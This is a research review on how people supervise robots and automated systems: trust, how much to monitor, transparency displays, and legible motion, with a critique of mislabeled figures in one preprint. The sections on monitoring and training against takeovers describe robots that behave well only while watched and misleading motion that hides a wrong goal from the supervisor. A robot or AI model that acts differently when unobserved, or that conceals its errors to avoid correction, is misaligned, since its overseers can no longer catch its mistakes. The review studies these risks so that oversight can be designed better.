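Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, nearly all of them students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. Participants had a different map from the robot's and were told that the robot should take the shortest route. In each round, they could watch the robot step by step and stop it, or label images for an extra 100 points. They earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal and 50 if they stopped it for doing something wrong, and they lost 200 if it failed. After each round, they rated their trust on a four-item questionnaire, and the rating determined the next task.

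For 18 people, the robot always took the expected route, and for 17 it always took its own optimal route. For another 20, it chose between the two at random. The remaining 24 had the trust-aware robot, which took the expected route at the two lower trust levels and its own optimal route at the two higher ones. No group had a robot that used balanced plans.

After the last round, trust averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the trust-aware robot, compared with 0.55 with the random one (p = 0.032) and 0.39 with the one that always took its own route (p = 0.0008). Trust rose faster with the robot that always conformed, but the growth in trust from the first round to the last did not differ significantly between that robot and the trust-aware one (p = 0.149).

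The total cost of the robot's work and the participant's watching averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the one that always conformed. Most of this gap probably comes from a single task. At the highest trust level, the expected route in that task had a cost of 500, compared with 19 for the robot's own route. Six trips at 500 would account for 3,000 of the 3,170. In the other three tasks, the expected routes had costs of 8, 12 and 17, compared with 6, 6 and 8 for the robot's own routes. The experiment therefore shows that conforming can greatly increase the total cost when the expected route is very bad, but it provides less evidence about ordinary detours.

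Zahedi and colleagues excluded anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer, because these people had seen too little of the robot's behavior. Judging from the reported statistics, this removed between a quarter and a third of the participants in each comparison of trust. These were the people who watched least, and their behavior matters most if a robot will act differently when nobody is looking. The paper does not report how often people stopped each robot, so the policy's effect on takeovers is unclear.

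Trust is also a weaker predictor of how much people watch the robot than the model assumes. Zahedi's (2023) dissertation, *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, reports that among 62 participants in the wider experiment, people with more trust watched less, but the correlation was only −0.21. A robot that relied on a person's trust rating would therefore often be wrong about whether that person was watching.

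### When the robot's map is wrong

The trust-aware policy reduces takeovers partly by making the supervisor watch less. The robot would eventually take an unexpected route in about 85 percent of tasks, and the supervisor would not be watching in about two-thirds of those. These figures are based on the estimated rates of watching and on the assumption, used in the experiment's planner, that she loses trust each time she sees an unexpected route.

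If the robot's map is right, this saves everyone time. The supervisor would have stopped the robot if she had been watching, but she was labeling images, so it delivered the parcel by the faster route.

If the robot's map is wrong, the supervisor would have been right to stop it. For example, the warehouse staff might have closed part of the south loop because the floor is unsafe, and the supervisor might know this when the robot does not. She would have a 72 percent chance of watching when the robot took the loop at the lowest trust level, but only a 23 percent chance at the highest. Less watching prevents needed takeovers as well as unnecessary ones. Readable motion, by contrast, should in principle help a supervisor tell good reaches from bad ones.

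The supervisor's trust also rests on the wrong evidence. The robot earned it by taking routes she expected, which shows that it can follow those routes safely. But it also relies on that trust when it takes routes she would have questioned, and she has seen few of those. In the model, an unexpected route that she does not watch even raises her trust, as long as the robot finishes the task. A robot that crossed the unsafe floor and still finished the task would therefore be watched less the next time.

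Zahedi's dissertation defines trust as appropriate when the supervisor's estimate of the robot's chance of meeting her requirements equals its actual chance. By that standard, even very high trust can be appropriate if the robot's map is reliable. But the decision process has no term for whether trust is appropriate, so it raises trust whenever doing so lowers the expected cost.

Zahedi and colleagues say they assume the robot's model of the task is correct. In case it isn't, they suggest that the robot allow for a small chance of failing while nobody is watching and attach a large penalty to that outcome, which would give it a reason not to encourage complete trust. This should help a robot that estimates its own errors realistically, but it would do little for one that puts the chance of an unsafe floor at zero, unless its designers added some doubt themselves, which Zahedi and colleagues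 also suggest.

### How much a supervisor should watch

In *To Monitor Or Not*, Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) ask how little a supervisor can watch a robot and still give it a reason to choose a plan she would accept.

In their example, a robot has to bring coffee and a parcel to someone's desk. It can deliver them one at a time, which any supervisor would accept, or carry both on one tray, which is quicker but could ruin the parcel if the coffee spills. Some supervisors would object to the tray, and the robot doesn't know whether its own supervisor is one of them. She can check its plan in advance, watch it work, or do neither. Sengupta and colleagues assume that the robot is not malicious and won't show her one plan and carry out another.

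If she never checks, the robot does best by using the tray. If she always checks, it makes separate deliveries and her checking seems a waste of time, but it would go back to the tray if she stopped. The solution is for her to check at random, just often enough that the robot does better by making separate deliveries.

Separate deliveries cost the robot 17.80, including planning. Using the tray costs 13.54 if she isn't watching and 26.54 if she watches and stops it. If she watches with probability q, using the tray costs 13.54 + 13q on average, which exceeds 17.80 when q is above 0.33. The recommended policy is therefore to watch about a third of the time.

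Checking plans in advance works too. With the tray, the robot loses 23.54 if the supervisor rejects the plan before it starts, so she would need to check about 43 percent of plans. In the paper's example, she loses 0.95 by checking a plan and 8 by watching a whole delivery. She would therefore lose about 0.4 per task by checking 43 percent of plans, compared with 2.6 by watching a third of the deliveries. Random checks before the robot starts look like the better policy where it can display its plan in a form people understand.

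These percentages apply to a robot that expects its supervisor to object to the tray. If the robot puts the chance of an objection at only 50 percent, the threat of being stopped is half as strong, and she would have to watch about 66 percent of the time or check 85 percent of plans.

People do not easily find the recommended amount of monitoring. Sengupta and colleagues asked 32 graduate students to divide an hour between monitoring the robot and grading papers for pay. In the first of five trials, five people came close to the best division, 18 monitored more than they needed to, and nine monitored so little that the robot chose the risky plan. They avoided extremes in later trials, but in the last trial their choices still differed significantly from the best division.

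In a later version of the paper, *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior*, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2019) tested whether it helps to advise people how much to watch. They told half of 26 students that they should watch at least 10 of the robot's 29 steps. By the last of seven rounds, how much these students watched did not differ significantly from the recommendation, while how much the other students watched did. The experiment shows that people will follow such advice, but it doesn't show how real robots would respond to being watched, because the simulated robot was programmed to behave safely if people watched enough.

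The game also gives a supervisor reason to be careful about watching less as her trust grows. At the highest trust level in the trust-aware experiment, people watched about 23 percent of the time, which would be too little to keep the coffee robot from using the tray. Sengupta and colleagues warn that a robot could behave safely until its supervisor stops watching and then exploit her trust when the stakes are high.

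Random checks deter a robot only from plans that it expects its supervisor to reject. They cannot deter the warehouse robot from crossing an unsafe floor that its map shows as sound. If she watches a third of the time, she has a chance to stop only about a third of these dangerous trips. How much she should watch depends on how often the robot's map is wrong and how much harm an error could do, even if the robot has always behaved as she expected.

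## Telling supervisors what the robot will do and where it may fail

The warehouse robot's supervisor could stop it from crossing an unsafe floor if she knew that its map showed the floor as sound. She couldn't tell this from the robot's movement, but a screen could show her the map before the robot set off. Designers have also tried lights, projected paths, speech and augmented reality, which lays graphics over a person's view of the scene. Researchers call this transparency, which *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) defines as giving people enough information about a system's internal state to do what they are trying to do.

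### What displays add and what they cost

At the packing bench, a spotlight on the red box could show the supervisor the arm's goal before the arm moved, well before her deadline for taking over. The arm could then take the shortest path instead of a legible detour.

Each channel can carry something that motion can't, and each makes its own demands on attention:

| Channel | What it adds to motion | Cost in attention |
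|---|---|---|
| Spotlight or projected path | The goal or route before the robot moves | Small, but only if she is looking at that spot |
| Augmented reality | What the robot has detected, and where | Clutter over the scene she is watching |
| Speech | Reasons, even for someone looking away | Takes seconds to hear and interrupts other work |
| Displayed plan | Later steps, which she can reject in advance | Reading time, with her eyes off the robot |
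| Displayed uncertainty | When the robot is more likely to be wrong | Quick to read, but she still has to find the error |

Some cars also use touch. *ELI*, a 2026 paper on a conversational interface for drivers, describes steering wheels that push back when the driver's steering conflicts with the automation's.

Walker warns that a robot is a hazard if it overwhelms people with status information or distracts them with badly timed alerts, and that a poor display can be worse than no display.

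### Accepting and rejecting a machine's advice

Experiments with unmanned vehicles have measured how often people accept wrong advice from automation and how often they reject correct advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose which of two vehicles to send on each of 200 simulated missions. A program called the Recommender proposed a vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept its choice or send the other vehicle. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, all of which could change with conditions such as rain on the route.

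On half the missions, a brief display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to each of these three qualities. On the other half, a fuller display also showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had included. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a careful participant could catch the mistake. About half of the participants also saw a confidence label with each proposal, and had learned that "highly confident" meant 90 percent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent.

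Rejecting correct advice corresponds to an unnecessary takeover, and accepting wrong advice to a missed one:

| What participants saw | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Brief display | 14% | 28% |
| Fuller display | 9% | 27% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 13% | 26% |
| "Highly confident" | 9% | 36% |

(The original article printed the acceptance rates behind the 14 and 9 percent the wrong way round, and Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025), in *Correction*, put them right.)

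Across 100 missions, the fuller display prevented about four unnecessary rejections, but participants still accepted about seven wrong proposals. They made correct decisions about a second faster than with the brief display and rated their workload lower.

Signal detection theory helps explain why only one kind of error fell. It separates sensitivity, which is how well people tell good advice from bad, from their criterion, which is how readily they reject advice. Sensitivity is

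z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z is the inverse of the Φ used earlier and turns a probability back into a position on the normal curve. Average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 with the fuller display, but participants also became more inclined to agree. Applied to the average rates in the table, the theory implies that with an unchanged criterion they would have rejected 11 percent of correct advice and accepted 23 percent of wrong advice. Both errors would have fallen. In practice, the greater readiness to agree canceled the improvement in catching mistakes.

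Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments on this task and found the same pattern. In the two newest experiments, 161 people could choose whether to see the fuller display during one block of missions. They chose it 41 percent of the time, and a fifth of them never did. In the experiment that varied the stakes, people did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would reduce their bonus by more. Being able to choose did not make their decisions more accurate.

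People may check a machine's reasoning mainly when they expect it to be wrong. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people either a more or a less reliable version of the program. A fuller display helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable version, but people using the more reliable version still tended to accept too much of its advice. This tendency is not inevitable, since a systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes research in which transparency helped people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

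The confidence labels had no overall benefit. Participants relied more on proposals labeled "highly confident", which was sensible because only a tenth of those were wrong. But they were no better at telling which of those proposals were wrong. In total, they made about 15 errors per 100 missions, compared with 16 for people who saw no labels.

A supervisor with no other information should gain a little more from the labels. Suppose the packing-bench supervisor sees the same labels, believes them, and takes over with probability Φ(3 − 4p), as before. In 100 reaches, she would interrupt 34 good ones and stop 16 bad ones, compared with 37 and 13 without labels. Unlike a spotlight, which shows her the goal of each reach, a label gives her only the odds for a whole group of reaches.

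### Explanations and overlays in automated cars

A driver has less time than the students had. Some automated cars issue a takeover request, a signal asking the driver to take control. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) describes a simulator study with 30 people that compared two spoken assistants, which talked to drivers as the car approached hazards such as roadworks and fog. One assistant explained what was happening and why in a single message. The other explained only what was happening unless the driver asked for more. All the information was accurate for one group of drivers, and 67 percent of it was accurate for the other.

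Drivers with the brief assistant complied with fewer takeover requests when its information was unreliable (p = 0.035). With the assistant that always gave reasons, compliance did not differ significantly between reliable and unreliable information (p = 0.63). Taylor and colleagues suspect that the reasons made drivers trust an unreliable assistant too much. That is plausible, but a significant result for one assistant and a nonsignificant result for the other do not show that the effect of reliability differed between them.

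The effect on takeover time is clearer. Drivers took over in 2.45 seconds when the information was unreliable and 1.54 seconds when it was accurate. At 24 meters per second, a car travels about 22 meters in the extra 0.91 seconds. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

Much of the evidence on warnings of uncertainty still consists of ratings. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, gave 60 people in an online simulation a preparatory alert before some takeover requests. With the alert, participants felt more prepared and better understood the reason for the request. These results don't show that an alert makes people take over at the right moments.

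A car issues no takeover request when it fails to detect a problem. *Walking the Line* proposes showing the car's planned route on the windshield, so that the driver can see when it leads into something the car has missed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested overlays of this kind with 48 drivers in a simulator. Some drivers saw colored boxes around the objects the car had detected, others saw a green line showing its path over the next few seconds, and the rest saw both or neither. Each driver went through six failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The pedestrian would have no box, or the green line would cross the pedestrian's path.

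The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and the planned path increased their trust the most. Takeovers seemed to improve because drivers were more aware. Greater trust is of doubtful benefit when the car is about to hit someone. All six test events were failures, so the experiment provides evidence about missed takeovers but not about unnecessary ones. Boxes might well have prevented some unnecessary takeovers in the overtaking study, where drivers were unsure what the car had detected.

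### Showing the few situations that matter most

A supervisor could also learn in advance where a robot is likely to need her, which would leave her free to watch it rather than a screen. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing her how it acts in critical states, the situations where the choice of action matters most. A state is critical if

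value of the best action − average value of all actions > t

where the values are the robot's own estimates and t is a threshold that the designer chooses.

Suppose a car has five possible actions. On an empty highway, the best is worth 10 and the average is 9.6, so the gap is 0.4. When the car ahead slams on its brakes, braking is worth 10 and the other four actions are worth −20 each. The average is then −14 and the gap is 24. With a threshold of 5, only the second situation is critical.

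After the preview, when a situation matters to the supervisor, she should leave the robot alone if she has seen it handle similar situations correctly and take over if the preview showed nothing like it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that treats a pedestrian on a crosswalk as critical but not one crossing elsewhere. A passenger who noticed the omission would know to be ready when someone crosses away from a crosswalk.

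In Huang and colleagues' first experiment, 72 people judged a program that played the video game Pong. The researchers deliberately put a specific flaw in some of the previews. People reacted strongly when a preview showed the program making the wrong move, and were more willing to take over in similar situations. They reacted much less when a preview left out a critical state, although the method depends on people noticing such gaps. Even after a flawless preview, nearly half would have taken over in situations they had just seen the program handle correctly.

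The second experiment used two driving programs, one trained for longer than the other. They crashed about equally often, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each program, ten random states or a one-minute recording. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations.

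Only people who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse program (p = 0.001). They were also less inclined to take over in general. A good method should achieve this, but the test combined the answers for seven situations, so it shows that people could tell which program was worse and is weaker evidence that they would know exactly when to step in. Participants were also answering questions about pictures, not supervising a moving car.

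### Showing what the robot cannot do

Sometimes a robot detects partway through a task that it needs help. If it grips a cup that is too heavy to lift and then stops, an onlooker may not know what it was trying to do or why it stopped. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) have the robot act out the attempt. Its hand stays on the cup while its elbow rises, copying the upward motion the hand would have made if the cup were lighter.

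The planner looks for a smooth, collision-free motion that keeps the hand where it got stuck. It rewards each of the other body parts for moving in the direction the hand should have gone, with a score proportional to

distance moved × (cos θ)^k

where θ is the angle between the two directions. With k = 1, an elbow that moves 14 cm at 45 degrees to the right direction scores 9.9, almost as much as one that moves 10 cm in exactly the right direction. With k = 3, the value Kwon and colleagues used in their user studies, the diagonal movement scores only 4.9. A higher k therefore discourages large but misleading gestures. The robot makes the attempt quickly, returns more slowly, and does this three times.

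Kwon and colleagues showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. When the robot acted out the attempt, 95 percent of viewers picked the right goal from four options, compared with 60 percent when it just repeated the failed action. Viewers also had a better idea of why the robot failed, and were more willing to help it, when it acted out the attempt.

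The study did not measure takeovers. If such motions work for supervisors, they might well lead to more and better takeovers, because a person who knows that the cup is too heavy can lift it or empty it. But the robot has to detect that it is stuck, and the method covers only tasks in which the hand can't move where it should. The method can't express a failure of perception, such as failing to detect an obstacle.

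### When the display is wrong

Unlike a robot's movements, a display is separate from its behavior and can itself be wrong. It may accurately show the robot's mistaken estimate of its surroundings, as with the warehouse robot's map or the missing box around a pedestrian. Comparing the display with the world can help a supervisor catch the mistake, though she has to notice that something is missing. If she relies on the display instead of looking, she will make the same mistake as the robot.

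A display can also fail to match what the robot will do. A coding agent normally runs the command it displays for approval, but a robot arm whose neural network chooses one small movement at a time may have no stored path to show, so its designers would have to predict one with a separate model. A preview of critical states can have the same problem. Huang and colleagues mostly identified these states from the value estimates that the robot had learned alongside its policy, because the estimates were a more reliable guide than the randomness of the policy's choices. If the estimates and the policy disagree, the preview may leave out situations that matter. A preview also goes out of date when the robot keeps learning, including from the supervisor's takeovers.

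Engineers can catch some of these mismatches by comparing the paths a robot displayed with the paths it took. They could also make the robot stop whenever it strays more than a few centimeters from the displayed path. The supervisor would then see a pause instead of an unexpected movement, although frequent stops give her another reason to take over.

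## Tests of whether readable motion changes when people step in

A supervisor who doubts a robot's display can still watch how it moves. Legible motion helped people in the tea-order study tell sooner which cup the robot was moving toward, but this doesn't mean they would take over at better moments. Wang and colleagues tested this at Yale, in the experiment that produced the earlier figures on unnecessary corrections.

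### Sixty people and a robot arm

Each participant stood beside the arm as it tried to match colored shapes to holes, making 16 attempts for each of four shapes. A participant who thought the arm was going wrong could grab it and push it to the right place. The arm gave way to any push and, once released, went on to the nearest hole.

Before starting, participants practiced moving the arm and saw one successful attempt and one that needed correcting. The experimenter then left them alone with the robot. Wang and colleagues told participants the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. The robot actually followed preset paths, and everyone received the full bonus.

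There were six groups of ten people. For three groups, the arm was going to succeed in 25 percent of attempts, and for the other three, in 75 percent. At each success rate, one group saw predictable motion, and another saw legible motion, which the researchers planned with Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. The third saw deliberately illegible motion, in which the arm first moved toward holes it was not going to use.

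Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to lead to earlier corrections, fewer missed failures and fewer unnecessary corrections. They also expected people to trust the more competent robot, and so to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They expected more unnecessary corrections with the less competent robot.

### No clear effect of legibility

Legibility had no significant effect on how many failures people missed or how many good reaches they corrected. Nor did the results support the prediction that people would correct legible motion earlier:

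| Robot and motion | Average time until correction | Share of path remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 75% successful, legible | 13.6 s | 16.1% |
| 75% successful, predictable | 13.5 s | 14.2% |
| 25% successful, legible | 14.8 s | 4.4% |
| 25% successful, predictable | 14.3 s | 4.6% |

According to these figures, people corrected the more competent robot earlier, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had predicted. The difference was highly significant for both kinds of motion, but the test treated all 1,950 corrections as independent. Corrections by the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

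The experiment was too small to show that legibility makes no difference. Among the 30 people supervising the more competent robot, the rate of unnecessary corrections averaged 9.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If the spread was similar within each group of ten, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between legible and predictable motion was about 16 points. Legible motion could have prevented nearly all the unnecessary corrections, or doubled them, without producing a significant result. An experiment of the same design would need well over 100 people per group to reliably detect a drop by half.

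Legible motion also had little chance to help in this task. On average, the arm had covered between 84 and 96 percent of its path when people stepped in, and by then even a straight path makes the goal fairly obvious. Participants could wait that long because they could still push the arm to the right hole at the last moment.

Legible motion also can't reveal half of the planned failures early. In these, the arm was heading for a spot close to the right hole but would miss the hole. A path that makes the red hole look like the obvious destination doesn't show that the shape will land beside it, and may be falsely reassuring.

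In a follow-up, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used another method to study what prompts a correction. They trained a neural network on 3,585 corrections to predict whether and when a person would correct a reach. The network received seven measures of the arm's motion over time, including a legibility score. The researchers then removed one measure at a time to see whether the predictions got worse.

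Predictions got worse when the network lost information about how efficient the path was, how directly the arm was moving toward the correct hole or how consistent its direction was. The paper does not report that removing legibility had the same effect. But the measures overlap. An arm that moves straight toward one hole also tends to reveal that it is going there, so the network could probably recover much of the missing information from the other measures. Early corrections were also rare in this dataset.

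The full network predicted corrections better than one that received only a measure of efficiency, which models of when people intervene usually rely on. Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to a movement's history as well as its current state. This agrees with the finding that people take over after a robot has stalled for a while.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Someone who corrects every reach will never miss a failure but will also correct reaches that would have succeeded, so neither kind of error is informative by itself. Signal detection theory, which earlier helped explain how people used the Recommender's advice, combines both.

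Suppose that each reach gives the supervisor an impression of how wrong it looks. Her impressions of good reaches form one bell curve, and her impressions of bad reaches form another, centered further along the scale. Sensitivity is the distance between the two centers, measured in standard deviations. The formula used for the Recommender gives this distance if leaving a reach alone counts as accepting advice. She takes over when her impression passes a certain point, and the criterion is the position of that point relative to the midpoint between the curves:

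criterion = −½ × [z(share of bad reaches corrected) + z(share of good reaches corrected)]

A negative criterion means that she takes over readily, and a positive one that she holds back.

In the first packing-bench example, the supervisor took over from 84 percent of ambiguous reaches, whether they were good or bad, so her sensitivity was 0 and her criterion was −1. With readable motion, she took over from 21 percent of good reaches and 99.7 percent of bad ones, so her sensitivity rose to 3.6 and her criterion stayed the same. If legible motion works as intended, it should raise sensitivity. A robot that merely looked confident would raise the criterion instead, and the supervisor would take over less often from both good and bad reaches.

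Wang and colleagues did not report either measure, but the average rates in their preprint allow a rough estimate:

| Robot | Bad reaches missed | Good reaches corrected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% successful | 11.27% | 2.02% | 3.26 | +0.42 |
| 75% successful | 2.81% | 9.83% | 3.20 | −0.31 |

People seem to have told good reaches from bad ones about equally well with both robots, but they stepped in more readily with the more competent one. These estimates are approximate because they use group averages, which tend to distort both measures when people have different criteria for stepping in. The preprint's text doesn't give average error rates for each style of motion, so the same calculation can't show whether legible motion helped people tell good reaches from bad ones.

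It is odd that people would be quicker to correct the better robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a competent robot and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Earlier research also found that people demand more of competent robots.

But that would be a poor strategy for minimizing errors. A supervisor should be quick to correct if three reaches in four will fail, and hold back if three in four will succeed. With a sensitivity of about 3.2, and both kinds of error equally bad, the best criterion is about −0.34 for the less competent robot and +0.34 for the more competent one. The estimates in the table are almost exactly the reverse.

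### Figures that do not fit together

A simpler explanation may be that some of the preprint's labels are swapped. The preprint also reports a false omission rate, the share of uncorrected reaches that were going to fail. This was 4.10 percent for the less competent robot and 7.08 percent for the more competent one.

Those figures do not follow from the others. Each supervisor of the less competent robot saw 48 bad reaches and 16 good ones. If supervisors missed 11.27 percent of the bad reaches, they left between five and six of them uncorrected, along with nearly all 16 good ones. About 26 percent of the uncorrected reaches would have been failures. The same calculation for the more competent robot gives about 1 percent.

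Averaging over participants doesn't explain the gap. Each person saw at most 64 reaches, so someone who missed five failures had a false omission rate of at least 5 in 64. With an average of 5.4 missed failures per person, the average rate must be at least 8.5 percent, twice the reported figure.

The table below compares three interpretations of the labels with other results in the preprint. The first number in each pair is for the less competent robot.

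| Reading of the labels | Total corrections | Uncorrected reaches that were bad | Corrections that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1,287 and 608 | 26% and 1% | 1% and 23% |
| Both error rates exchanged | 1,447 and 455 | 9% and 4% | 3% and 6% |
| Only the missed rate exchanged | 1,409 and 567 | 8% and 4% | 1% and 25% |
| Reported | 1,411 and 539 | 4% and 7% | No significant difference |

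Swapping the labels on both error rates gives false omission rates of about 9 and 4 percent. These are close to the reported 7 and 4 percent if the labels on that measure are swapped too. All these figures would then be consistent with a single mistake, in which the error analysis swapped the names of the two robots. The fit is just as good for the second half of the experiment, which the preprint reports separately.

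This would also explain why the share of corrections that were unnecessary did not differ significantly between the robots. If the printed labels were correct, that share would be about 1 percent for one robot and 23 percent for the other, and the test would probably have detected a gap that large.

The total number of corrections best fits a different mistake, in which only the labels for missed failures and false omissions are wrong and those for unnecessary corrections are right. In that case, sensitivity would be about 3.96 for the less competent robot and 2.50 for the more competent one, with criteria close to zero for both. Competency would then have affected how well people told good reaches from bad ones, but not how readily they stepped in. None of the three readings reproduces every reported number, so something else may also be wrong.

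These figures come from the preprint, and the version in the ACM/IEEE human-robot interaction conference proceedings (2025) may differ. The 2026 follow-up, by three of the same researchers, repeats the finding that people corrected the more competent robot earlier and sometimes unnecessarily. However, it says the original study had 120 participants, twice as many as the preprint reports, and doesn't explain the difference. Resolving this would require the original data.

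If both error rates are mislabeled, people missed more failures by the competent robot and made more unnecessary corrections of the incompetent one, as Wang and colleagues predicted. About one in 16 corrections of the competent robot would then have been unnecessary, rather than more than one in five.

If people actually make more unnecessary corrections when a robot often fails, some of the study's advice would also be backward. Wang and colleagues suggest that a competent robot might occasionally make deliberate, harmless mistakes so that people stop correcting it unnecessarily, but such mistakes would then lead to more of these corrections.

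Each style of motion had ten people with each robot, so swapping the robots' names does not change the result for legibility, which compares the styles.

### Less steering with a legible assistant

*Legible Shared Autonomy*, the 2026 study of robot arms that help a user steer, provides stronger evidence that legible motion changes what people do. Liu and colleagues designed both experiments so that an efficient path would be ambiguous.

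In the simulation, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot toward one of two objects that were close together on the far side of the screen. The assistance gave legibility a weight of 0, 5 or 10 relative to progress toward the goal. Each participant made five attempts at each weight. Halfway through every attempt, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood the user's intention and which object it had inferred.

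| Weight on legibility | Said the robot understood | Identified the inferred object | Rating for intuitiveness | Rating for collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.4 | 7.0 |

With no weight on legibility, people identified the inferred object about as often as they would have by guessing. A moderate weight removed nearly all the doubt and also reduced steering. The higher weight did not reduce steering significantly further, and some participants disliked it because the robot seemed too assertive.

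The second experiment used a real arm and two small boxes 8 centimeters apart. Fifteen people reached for a box five times with standard assistance and five times with legible assistance. Their control effort, measured by how hard they pushed the joystick, was 27 percent lower with legible assistance (p = 0.004). Each reach took 12 percent longer on average, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. If the 27 percent refers to average effort during a reach, as it did in the simulation, people did about 18 percent less steering in total.

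Liu and colleagues argue that users steered less because they could see that the robot had understood. The simulation supports this, since understanding rose and steering fell at the same settings. With the real arm, they did not stop to ask people what they believed, partly for safety, so the evidence for that part of the explanation comes from the simulation and from ratings.

A supervisor starts with her hands off the robot, and the effort of taking hold of it may already keep her from interfering, so the 27 percent is not an estimate of how many takeovers legible motion would prevent.

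The experiments also did not test what happens when the robot is confident in a wrong guess. Legible motion should reveal the mistake earlier, but Liu and colleagues warn that it could also make the guess harder for the user to ignore.

As the robot becomes more confident and nears its goal, the weight on the user's input can fall from 60 to 20 percent. A user who noticed late that the robot was heading for the wrong box would struggle to redirect the arm just when she most needed to. Her steering also updates the robot's estimate of her goal, so steering toward the right box should eventually correct the error. But when the two boxes are almost in line, steering toward one looks much like steering toward the other. Users might steer less when the robot is right and still have more trouble recovering when it is wrong, so an experiment has to include both cases to show which matters more.

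### How few direct tests there are

Wang and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of how a robot's competency and legibility affect its supervisors' corrections. A limited search of papers since June 2024 found no other experiment that varied the legibility of a robot's motion and counted takeovers. Others may exist, particularly older ones or ones that use different terms, but direct evidence of how legibility affects takeovers is scarce.

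Related experiments each address only part of the question. The tea-order study varied legibility, but its participants had no reason to stop the robot. In the hallway study, Goyal and colleagues measured how smoothly people walked and what they thought of the robot. The safe-set experiment counted unnecessary takeovers and found fewer when vehicles turned away from obstacles earlier, but it varied when the vehicles turned, not how clearly their paths revealed their destinations.

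A more informative test of legible motion would use failures in which the robot reaches for the wrong goal, and would make people decide whether to step in before an efficient path revealed the goal. If each person supervised every style of motion, differences between people would matter less and the experiment could be much smaller. The experiment would also need enough good and bad reaches of each style to estimate sensitivity and criterion separately.

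## How training against takeovers can teach a robot to look safe

Experimenters who count only takeovers can mistake a confident-looking robot for a good one. If the robot is also trained on that count, it learns whatever behavior reduces takeovers, and the mistake can grow as training continues.

Other methods besides RLIF, whose only reward signal is a penalty for takeovers, also discourage them. *Robot Learning on the Job* sets two objectives, a higher task reward and fewer expected interventions. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) takes a driving program's ordinary reward and subtracts a penalty at the first moment of each takeover. People also step in when the driving is fine, as they did in the overtaking study, although the 2021 paper assumes they do so only when the program drives badly. Penalizing takeovers can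 make a robot timid if they were unnecessary and can teach it to hide its mistakes if they were needed.

### Two training targets

Legible planning scores a path by how much probability an observer gives to the robot's true goal. A path that suggests some other goal scores badly, even if the true goal is a mistake. A takeover penalty favors any behavior that keeps the supervisor from stepping in, regardless of what she believes or whether she is right.

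When the robot is doing the right thing, both targets favor motion that makes this obvious. They conflict when the robot is wrong, because legible motion then makes a takeover more likely. In the example with two boxes, suppose the order is for the red box but the arm is going to the blue one. The supervisor expects the arm to be right three times in four and, as before, takes over with probability Φ(3 − 4p), where p is the probability she assigns to it going for red. The table compares three ways of reaching the blue box, when the hand has traveled a little over one unit.

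| Path to the blue box | Total length | Her belief that the goal is blue | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing out to the blue side | 2.57 | 49% | 83% |
| Straight | 2.24 | 40% | 72% |
| Swing out to the red side, then cross over | 3.61 | 11% | 28% |

A legible planner would swing the hand to the blue side, while a robot trained only to avoid takeovers would swing it to the red side. The hand still has to cross to the blue box eventually, so the misleading motion prevents a takeover only if it lasts until the supervisor no longer has time to stop the hand.

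For a robot that can pick up the red box, doing so is better than concealment. Concealment is more likely to help when the robot can't do the task, perhaps because its gripper is too weak, or when learning to do the task takes much longer than learning to look good.

A robot can learn to look safe without any representation of its own failure, because reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior led to fewer penalties more likely. If supervisors tend to step in when a gripper hesitates, training will remove the hesitation, even from attempts that are about to fail.

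### Takeovers in 100 tasks

An invented example shows how badly a count of takeovers can rank robots. Four versions of a robot each attempt 100 tasks. The baseline version would fail 10 of its tasks without help. Its supervisor recognizes 80 percent of those failures in time and also takes over in 12 tasks that would have gone well.

| Robot | Failures without help | Share recognized | Needed takeovers | Unnecessary takeovers | All takeovers | Uncaught failures |
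|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 80% | 8 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Legible | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 3 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| More competent | 5 | 80% | 4 | 12 | 16 | 1 |
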